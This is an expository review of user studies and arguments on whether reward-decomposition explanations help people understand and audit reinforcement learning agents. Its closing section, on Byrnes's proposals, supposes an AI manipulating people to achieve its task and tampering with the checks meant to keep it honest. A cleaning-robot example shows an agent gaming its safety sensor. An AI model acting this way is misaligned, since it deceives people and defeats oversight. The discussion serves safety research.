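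Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent must attack an object in one of four quadrants of a map. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points if it or its allies are damaged. The agent has six heads, one each for damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities.

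Each participant followed the agent through 14 decisions, predicting what it would attack before seeing what it did. One group saw no explanation. A second saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's values. A third saw bar charts of the component values for each action, and a fourth saw both. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored each description, giving 25% for each of four basic ideas, such as the agent's aim of maximising its score, with small bonuses for finer points and small deductions for errors.

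The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none (p = 0.005). A gap this large would arise in about 1 in 200 experiments if the explanations made no difference. Neither explanation alone improved scores significantly over no explanation. However, when Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who saw bars with everyone who didn't, the difference was significant (p = 0.012). Saliency maps are unlikely to account for it, because each side of the comparison included one group that saw them. The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.086).

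Some of the benefit may have come from the instructions. The researchers introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, which hints at two ideas that earned marks, that the agent maximises its score and that it looks ahead. Of the 46 people who mentioned the first idea, 36 had seen bars. Of the 13 who mentioned the second, 9 had. If only the groups with bars received this description, giving it to the control group too would have made the comparison fairer.

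### Predicting the next action

In the same experiment, no group was consistently better at predicting the agent's actions, and participants didn't improve with practice. The test was demanding because they had to predict each action before seeing its explanation, using only what they had learned from earlier decisions.

On four of the decisions, at least 75% of the participants with no explanation predicted the agent's action correctly. On three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. For one of these three, a participant with no explanation correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some participants with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

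In some cases the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones. No group predicted these attacks better than by guessing among the four quadrants, and in one case everyone who had seen only bars was wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these people needed saliency maps to realise how much the agent's own health mattered.

The bars may have helped participants predict the agent's decision when it attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of saving an ally. For this decision, 77% of participants predicted wrongly, and 68% of those who were right had seen bars. That is a modest advantage, since about half of all participants saw bars. Anderson and colleagues argue that averaging over such different decisions cancels out real effects. This is plausible, but they found these patterns by looking back through the results, so a new experiment would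 have to confirm them.

### Judging an agent's priorities

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) describes two online experiments in which people judged agents' priorities. In the first, with 127 participants after exclusions, the agents drove a car on a highway and earned points for changing lanes, speeding up and using the right-most lane. In the second, with 159 participants, the agents played Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers trained several agents in each domain with different reward sizes or weights. For each pair of reward components, participants said which one the agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent between them.

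The experiments varied whether participants saw component bars and how the moments they watched were chosen. The moments came either from a random sample of the agent's play or from HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects moments when the choice of action makes a large difference to the expected reward.

Bars significantly improved people's answers in both domains, however the researchers chose the moments. HIGHLIGHTS helped people without bars in Ms. Pac-Man but not on the highway, and adding it to the bars gave no significant overall gain in either domain. It may help people judge between components with similar rewards. One car earned 8 points for speed and 5 for changing lanes, and 55% of judgements about this pair were right with bars and HIGHLIGHTS, compared with 44% with bars and random moments, though the margins of error overlap. Without bars, 26% were right with HIGHLIGHTS and 18% with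 random moments.

People with bars saw still images while the others saw short videos, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bars. The bars made up for the lack of video, at least for this task. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have suited reward decomposition too well, since the charts nearly show the answer.

This is a particular concern in Ms. Pac-Man, where the charts covered only the action the agent chose, so participants could see which bar was largest but couldn't compare actions. The size of a reward didn't determine what an agent preferred either, because a maze holds far more normal pills than ghosts. The researchers instead decided the correct answers by observing each agent's Q-values and actions over several games. Participants who read the bars correctly were therefore partly reproducing the researchers' reading of the same values.

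### Whether the participants were right

Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, updating each head individually (the own-greedy update). They write that the learned values reflect the agent's true decision-making policy. This is correct in that the agent chooses actions by adding up these values, but own-greedy values can be based on wrong assumptions about what the agent will do.

Consider the highway agent that earned 8 points for the right-most lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speed. Suppose that it receives the lane and speed rewards at every step, the road is empty, the discount factor is 0.9, and the car is already driving fast in the right-most lane. Staying there is the best action, and the own-greedy agent also prefers it, by 117 to 112. The values for staying are:

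| Component | Own-greedy head | What the agent will collect |
|---|---|---|
| Right-most lane | 80 | 80 |
| Changing lanes | 27 | 0 |
| Speed | 10 | 10 |

The agent will never change lanes, but its lane-changing head predicts 27 points because that estimate is calculated as if the agent changed lanes at every later step. Someone who ranked the components by the own-greedy bars would put changing lanes second, which matches the reward sizes and would count as correct, while someone who ranked them by accurate values would put speed second and lose a mark.

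The highway participants who did well were therefore right about the agent's priorities in the sense of the relative sizes of its rewards. The experiment did not test whether they could predict what the agent would do or what rewards it would collect. Septon and colleagues checked that splitting the reward didn't reduce a highway agent's total reward, but they don't report comparing each head's predictions with the rewards that followed. The highway agents also lost 3 points for a crash, but no head represented this penalty separately, so participants could not have learned from the bars that a car had changed lanes to avoid a collision.

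### Adding a view of the alternative

Participants might interpret the bars better if they could also see what the agent does next. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) tested this with three of the same highway reward settings, again using HRA. Its method, COViz, plays a video of the car with a red rectangle showing where the car would have gone if it had taken the agent's second-best action and then followed the agent's usual policy for seven steps.

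In the first study, each of 115 participants saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 participants saw all three types but not the control. The table gives the average share of correct judgements about the agents' priorities and satisfaction on a seven-point scale.

| What participants saw | Correct, first study | Correct, second study | Satisfaction, first study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the agent's driving (control) | 0.31 | not included | 5.40 |
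| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 | 4.90 |
| Component bars | 0.45 | 0.48 | 5.06 |
| COViz and bars | 0.64 | 0.63 | 5.29 |

Participants who saw bars and COViz together did significantly better than those in every other condition in both studies. Bars alone did not differ significantly from COViz alone, and Amitai and colleagues report no significance test of bars alone against the control. They describe each explanation alone as better than random, which would be true only if participants could also answer that the agent had no preference, because guessing between two answers would score 0.50.

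The video shows what the agent's policy actually does, so it could correct a false impression from the own-greedy bars. But the combined version also showed bars for both the chosen and the second-best action, while the bars-only version showed them only for the chosen one. Some of the improvement may have come from comparing the two sets of bars. A group that saw both sets without the video would have separated these explanations. In the second study, practice may also have contributed, because participants always saw the combined version last.

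### Liking an explanation

In these experiments, better understanding did not bring higher satisfaction. In the first study by Amitai and colleagues, the control group gave the fewest correct answers but had the highest average satisfaction, although the differences in satisfaction weren't significant. In the second, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last, even though it had helped them most. Septon and colleagues found that bars improved people's answers without a matching rise in satisfaction or confidence.

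Towers and colleagues found a similar mismatch using other kinds of explanation. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life. They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal, which guessing would get right 25% of the time. People answered correctly 53.0% of the time when shown a video of the agent in a similar situation, but only 28.7% of the time when given a description of its next action. Yet they rated their understanding almost the same with both explanations, at 3.56 and 3.50 out of 5.

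One explanation showed the agent's expected reward at each future step, which splits the value by time instead of by component. People who saw it were right 34.9% of the time. They did well mainly on the agent that was trying to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards, and stayed close to chance on the other three. The study had no group without an explanation, so it can't show how much any explanation helped.

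Understanding an agent better may not help people make practical decisions about it. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), participants saw altered game images in which the agent would have acted differently. The images helped them understand the agents' strategies, but didn't help them choose a suitable agent for a given task. Participants were also dissatisfied with these explanations. None of the experiments with component bars asked people to choose an agent for a task, so they offer no comparable result.

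### Noticing a fault

These experiments came closest to testing fault detection by accident. After training, the agent in the strategy game attacked allies only when it had no other option, but its heads for damage to friendly forts still predicted large losses, even for many attacks on enemies. Anderson and colleagues traced these predictions to the Sarsa update, which made the values account for the random attacks on allies that the agent had made while exploring.

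Anderson and colleagues call the fault "paranoia". Only eight participants mentioned it, all of them from the group that saw bars. They made up roughly one in eight of that group, which had not been told to look for a fault. The participant with the highest-scoring description noticed that the agent gave a positive value to its own destruction, and concluded that it attacked large, healthy bases to take more damage and so spare its allies later. This may correctly explain how the values affected the agent's choices, even though the values greatly exaggerated the danger to allies.

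The eight reports show that component bars can make a fault visible to people without training in AI. They don't give a detection rate, because every participant watched the same agent. To measure one, researchers would need to show some people a faulty agent and others a sound one, with and without bars, and count both false alarms and missed faults.

The participants would also need to resemble the people who look for faults in practice. For *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023) recruited 54 software engineers from universities and industry to try XRL-DINE, a tool that combines reward decomposition with another method. They did the study because systems that keep learning while in use are hard to debug, and they measured how well the engineers performed tasks separately from how useful they found the tool.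 Anderson, Septon, Amitai and their respective colleagues all studied people with little or no background in AI, who may miss faults that an engineer would recognise in the same bars.

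## Arguments and tests on whether component values can support an audit

A developer looking for faults can tolerate component values that are sometimes wrong, because a false lead only wastes time. An auditor deciding whether an agent is safe to use needs stronger assurance, because wrong values may look plausible and the auditor may misinterpret correct ones.

### A correct total with the wrong split

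Suppose the correct values of an action are 5 for one component and −3 for another, while the heads output 9 and −7. Both pairs add up to 2, so the agent's choice is unaffected. If training measures the error only on the total, it won't correct the heads either. The loss is

$$\bigl(Q_1(s,a)+Q_2(s,a)-y\bigr)^2$$

and it stays the same if we add any function $f(s,a)$ to the first head and subtract it from the second. The function can take different values for different actions, so it can even reverse the apparent reason for a choice:

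| Action | Correct values | Learned values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 and −3 | 0 and 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

The agent prefers A by 1 point under both the correct and the learned values. Under the correct values, the first component favors A and the second counts against it, but the learned values reverse these roles.

HRA and drQ remove this freedom by giving each head its own target, but a head can still be wrong. For example, the crash head predicted positive penalties.

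Comparing each head's estimate with measured returns would catch the wrong split. In the first example, the returns would average about 5 and −3 over many runs that begin with the action in question, revealing errors of +4 and −4 in the estimates. If a component's return has a standard deviation of 10, the average of 100 runs has a standard error of 1, which is small enough to detect an error of 4.

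The check can require a lot of computation. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes running a frozen, trained policy 1,000 times from each of 64 fixed test points, for 1,000 steps per run, which adds up to 64 million steps for a single policy. The check also requires restarting from exactly the same state. For one simulated walker, this was possible from only some of the points, and a physical robot would rarely allow it.

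Measured returns can also be wrong. MacGlashan and colleagues note that some of their recorded flights ran out of time before the craft landed or crashed, so the returns left out whatever would have happened next. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 25 steps after the last recorded state would still have added 78% of its value to the return from that state.

### Small errors and useless predictions

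An average error depends on which states it includes. Suppose a lander makes 100 flights of 1,000 steps each and crashes once, with no sign of the crash until ten steps before it happens. The correct crash value is then about −100 on those ten steps and close to zero on all the others. A head that always outputs zero gives no warning of the crash, but its mean squared error is only about 1. A head that predicts the crash but is off by 2 points on every step has a higher error of 4.

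*What's a Good Prediction?* (Kearney, Koop and Pilarski, 2020) makes a similar argument about general value functions. In its thought experiment, a signal switches between 0 and 1. One estimator rises before the signal does, as a prediction should, while another repeats the signal's previous value. The second has the lower error, but if the signal indicated a collision, that estimator would rise only after the collision had happened. A perfect prediction would have no error, so the problem arises when choosing between imperfect ones.

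They also tested this in the video game Minecraft, where an agent moved around a square pen and learned to predict whether it would touch a wall if it reached out. One learner received features of the agent's view. The other received a single constant input, so it could only repeat what the agent had just felt. Both were scored with an error measure that researchers use for predictions about a policy the agent isn't following. This measure estimates how much a learner could still improve with its inputs, which favours a learner that has almost none. Over 250,000 steps, averaged across 30 runs, the learner with the constant input had the lower error.

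The damage appeared when Kearney and colleagues used each touch prediction as the signal for two more, about whether the agent could touch a wall after turning left or right. The versions that depended on the blind learner predicted a wall on the right before the agent had turned, and a wall on the left even as it turned away from one. Yet their measured error was only slightly higher than that of the good versions.

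Kearney and colleagues propose examining the learner itself. In their method, each weight $w$ has its own learning rate $\alpha$, which adapts during training. A useful input should end up with a large weight and a small learning rate, so they calculate the average of $|w|/\alpha$. This average separated the good predictions from the bad ones at both levels, whereas the learning rates alone separated only the later predictions. The experiment used linear learners, one of which the researchers had deliberately blinded, so it is unclear how well the measure would work for the heads of a deep network.

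*When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) observes that researchers had called such predictions knowledge without discussing when a prediction counts as knowledge. Component heads can at least be judged by their use, because the agent uses them to compare actions. An auditor should therefore check the differences in estimated value between actions, especially in states where a wrong choice would do the most harm.

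### Rewards that arrive together or exclude each other

Even perfectly accurate component values may leave out what an auditor needs to know, because they are averages. Suppose two components each have a value of 5. In one case, the agent is equally likely to receive 10 points from each component or nothing. In the other, it is equally likely to receive 10 points from only the first or 10 points from only the second. An agent that maximises the expected total is right to treat the two cases alike, but the chance of getting both rewards is 50% in the first and zero in the second. Splitting the values by time, as *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* does, would not reveal the difference, because each time step would still have only an average for each component.

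Zhang and colleagues developed a method called MD3QN that learns the joint distribution of the component returns. For each action, its network outputs 200 sample outcomes, and each sample lists one return per component. To form the training target, the method chooses the next action by the combined-greedy rule, takes that action's samples $Z_i$ and calculates

$$Y_i = r + \gamma Z_i$$

where $r$ is the list of component rewards just received. Each sample keeps its returns together, so the method preserves the information about which rewards occur in the same possible future.

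The loss then compares the network's samples $x$ with the target samples $y$, using a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]$$

The function $k$ is close to 1 for similar outcomes and close to 0 for very different ones. Suppose the network's samples are (10, 0) and (0, 10), while the targets are (10, 10) and (0, 0). Checking one component at a time would show no error, because both sets contain a 0 and a 10 for each component. In the joint comparison, two random draws from the same set match half the time, and draws from different sets never match. The loss is therefore about ½ − 0 + ½ = 1, and training will correct the pairing.

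For a fixed policy, Zhang and colleagues prove that repeating the exact update makes any starting joint distribution converge to the correct one. For an agent that is still improving its policy, they prove only that the expected total converges. An auditor usually examines a finished agent, so the stronger result applies, although a neural network only approximates the exact update. *Foundations of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) presents the first practical algorithms for joint distributions with proofs of convergence. A standard analysis for a single reward fails when there are two or more, they found. Their solution allows some of the learned probabilities to be negative as long as they all add up to 1, so an auditor could not read each one as a chance.

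The experimental evidence for MD3QN comes mainly from three small mazes, where the agent moved at random and the researchers could compare the learned samples with samples of the true outcomes. In one maze the rewards excluded each other, in another they always came together, and the third had four rewards with more complicated relationships. After 1.25 million frames of training on images, the learned samples closely matched the true ones in all three mazes. The result depended on the network's design, with a mismatch of 0.026 for the design the researchers chose and 1.541 for the worst alternative.

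In another maze, the agent had to collect more than 0.6 points of each of three colours. MD3QN chose the action with the highest chance of meeting all three conditions. Two rival methods learned a separate distribution for each colour and maximised either the sum or the product of the chances of meeting each condition. MD3QN did significantly better than both. To see why, suppose there are two rewards. Action A always gives exactly one of them, with equal chances, while action B gives both 40% of the time and otherwise neither. The chance of getting each reward is 50% with A and 40% with B, so the sum and the product are both higher for A, even though A never gives both rewards.

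Learning the joint distribution was less useful for raising game scores. Across six Atari games, MD3QN matched or beat HRA, but in several it did not beat a method that learned only the distribution of the total. Zhang and colleagues suspect that performance in these games doesn't depend on the joint distribution, which is plausible because correlation between the components doesn't change the expected total.

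Averages can also hide a rare, large loss within a single component. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* includes a test problem in which a safe action has average returns of 50 and 30 in two reward components. A risky action usually gives about 60 and 20 but occasionally gives −80 and 40. If the bad outcome has a 1% chance, the risky action's expected values are 58.6 and 20.2. An auditor who saw only those two values could not tell that the first component sometimes falls to −80.

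### What a head's name guarantees

A component head predicts whatever number the designer's code produces. Suppose a cleaning robot has a "safety" component that subtracts 10 points each time its bumper detects a collision. The robot learns to shove furniture aside with its arm, which the bumper can't detect. The safety head predicts no penalties and the robot receives none, so a comparison with measured returns finds no error, even though the name "safety" is misleading.

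To find this problem, an auditor needs evidence about safety that the reward doesn't use, such as video of the robot at work. Setting up situations where the bumper signal and real safety are likely to differ would also help.

Labels can be wrong even when the agent isn't exploiting anything. Zhang and colleagues divided Atari scores into components with arithmetic rules based on the number of points. In Ms. Pac-Man, their rules put the 200 to 1,600 points for eating a ghost in the fourth component. The same rules would also put a 5,000-point banana there, so "ghosts" would be the wrong name for that component. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) allows the discount factor to be a matrix, so later rewards from one component can count toward another's return. A name that fits a component's immediate reward may then not fit its value.

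There is little direct experimental evidence about misleading component names. The closest evidence comes from networks that learn a reward function from examples. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes an experiment in which an agent in a small grid world earned 1 point for reaching and covering a goal block. A network learned to reproduce this reward from an expert's play, and its output closely matched the true reward on familiar data. But hand-altered examples showed that it had learned a different rule. It gave a negative reward when a goal block was visible, rather than a positive reward when none was. In a new environment, this rule would have favoured behaviour that earned no true reward.

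Designers normally write reward components by hand, so the comparison with a safety head is inexact. The experiment still shows that a signal can match its description on all the usual data but measure something else, and that altered examples can reveal the mismatch.

### Components that arrive without names

Some methods find the components themselves, using only the total reward. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, look for a decomposition in which an agent can collect each component without collecting the others. If $U_i^{\pi_j}$ is the value of component $i$ under the best policy for component $j$, their basic score is

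$$\sum_i U_i^{\pi_i} - \sum_{i \ne j} U_i^{\pi_j}$$

averaged over starting states. Suppose an agent can go to one of two corners, each worth 1 point. If each corner has its own component, the score is 1 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 2. If each component gets half of both corners, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

Grimm and Singh tested the method on a grid with a reward in each of the four corners. A successful run with four components gave each corner its own component. Another run put all four corners in one component, and a third put three corners in one. The failed runs had lower scores, so for each experiment they produced four decompositions and kept the one with the highest score.

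In three Atari games, researchers had to work out afterward what the components represented. They let the agent play at random for 100,000 steps and plotted where on the screen each component gave its rewards. The components generally covered different regions. An auditor could describe one of them as "points from the upper left", but would learn little from that about the purpose of an action.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RD$^2$*, instead look for components that each depend on as little of the state as possible but use some information the others don't. In their simplest test, the agent gains 2 points for finding treasure and loses 2 for touching a monster, so the total is 0 both when neither happens and when both happen at once. Although RD² learned only from the total, it predicted components of 1.92 and −1.84 when both happened, and 0.11 and −0.15 when neither did. It could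 tell the two cases apart because one component relied on the positions of the agent and the treasure, and the other on those of the agent and the monster. What each component learned when the events happened separately therefore still applied when they coincided.

The researchers could confirm this split because they knew the true rewards. In Atari games, they examined which parts of the screen affected each component. In UpNDown, a driving game, one component responded to flags and the other to cars. But Lin, Yang and colleagues assign cars to the first component in one passage and to the second in another. The passages may describe different training runs. If so, a name given to a component in one run can't be carried over to the next.

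A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which published the RD² paper, asked what the method would do if it had more components than there were sources of reward. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier method that also finds components without prior knowledge. According to the RD² paper, this earlier method can divide rewards only for data that its own policy generates, so it would be of little use for examining actions the agent never takes.

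An auditor who names a learned component after watching some episodes should test that name on new episodes. For example, if the component represents flags, removing a flag should change its output, but removing a car should not.

### Changing the weights

MacGlashan and colleagues warn against doubling the safety component's values to predict what the agent would do if safety counted twice as much. The value estimates describe the current policy, and retraining with new weights would produce a different one.

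Suppose a coin lies two steps away, and the agent ignores it because the trip would use too much fuel. The coin head gives the first step toward the coin a value of 0, because the agent would turn back on its next move. Multiplying the coin's weight by 1,000 leaves the weighted value at 0, even though an agent trained with that weight would fetch the coin.

Reweighting correctly evaluates the existing policy. In the lander example, multiplying the fuel weight by 20 changes the value of coasting in the high state from 90 − 9 = 81 to 90 − 180 = −90, which is what the craft would score if it kept flying the same way. An agent trained with the new weight would never fire the engine and would score 0. The reweighted value is a lower limit on the best possible score, because the old policy is still available. To find out how a retrained agent would behave, the auditor has to retrain it, preferably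 more than once in case different runs produce different policies.

### Separate value signals in a model-based agent

Partly inspired by the brain, some writers on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend) want to keep value signals separate for safety. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* proposes that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals, which may train different parts of the cortex. It also describes the work of Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into a subsystem that learns during life and another that steers the learning.

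Byrnes applies this idea to agents that plan using a learned model of the world. He argues that one reward can't always train every part of such an agent. A young bird needs a reward for singing well to improve its song, but the part of its brain that decides how to spend its time needs nearly the opposite signal, so that the bird practises more when it sings badly. A single reward could also encourage wishful thinking. If the negative reward from a frightening sight changed every process that led up to it, including perception, a camper who saw a huge spider might learn not to notice spiders instead of learning to avoid them.

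Byrnes's main safety example is an AI system trying to invent a better solar panel. If the same reward trains its planning and its speech, it may learn to say whatever gets the panel built, even if it manipulates people. Byrnes would train the speech with a separate signal for clear and honest communication. He also suggests learning several assessments of every plan the system considers. Some would concern safety, such as whether the plan involves being honest, and others would concern progress on the task. Still others, such as whether the plan involves dogs, would only help people understand what the system was thinking about. These last assessments resemble general value functions that the aggregator ignores.

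This is an argument, not an experimental result, and Byrnes says he has no specific plan for carrying it out. One objection is that evolution could adjust the balance between signals over millions of trials in a fairly stable environment, while designers of an AI system may get no such chance, especially if its abilities and surroundings change quickly. Byrnes accepts that this may be true but doubts that conflict between subsystems can be avoided. People already use feedback and monitoring software to influence an AI system toward goals that differ from its current ones, and he considers it arbitrary whether these count as part of the system.

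Another objection is that the planning part could learn to deceive or tamper with the parts that are supposed to keep it honest. Byrnes calls this an obvious danger and hopes designers can install and verify good motivations before the system can undermine the tools they use to inspect it. A defender of a single reward could also reply that separate signals would be unnecessary if the reward were good enough. Byrnes agrees in principle but expects the system's motivations to be at least slightly wrong in practice.

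The labelling problem is also harder for this proposal. A designer can program a fuel penalty, but nobody knows how to locate a concept such as honesty or human flourishing in a world model that the system has learned. A head trained on a rough substitute for such a concept would predict the substitute instead.

In *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, an update to his series on these ideas, Byrnes expands his case against relying on interpretability alone, citing the scale of the systems, continual learning and competitive pressure. Continual learning would particularly complicate an audit based on component values. Comparing the heads' estimates with measured returns tests them against one version of the policy, which may change with the next update.
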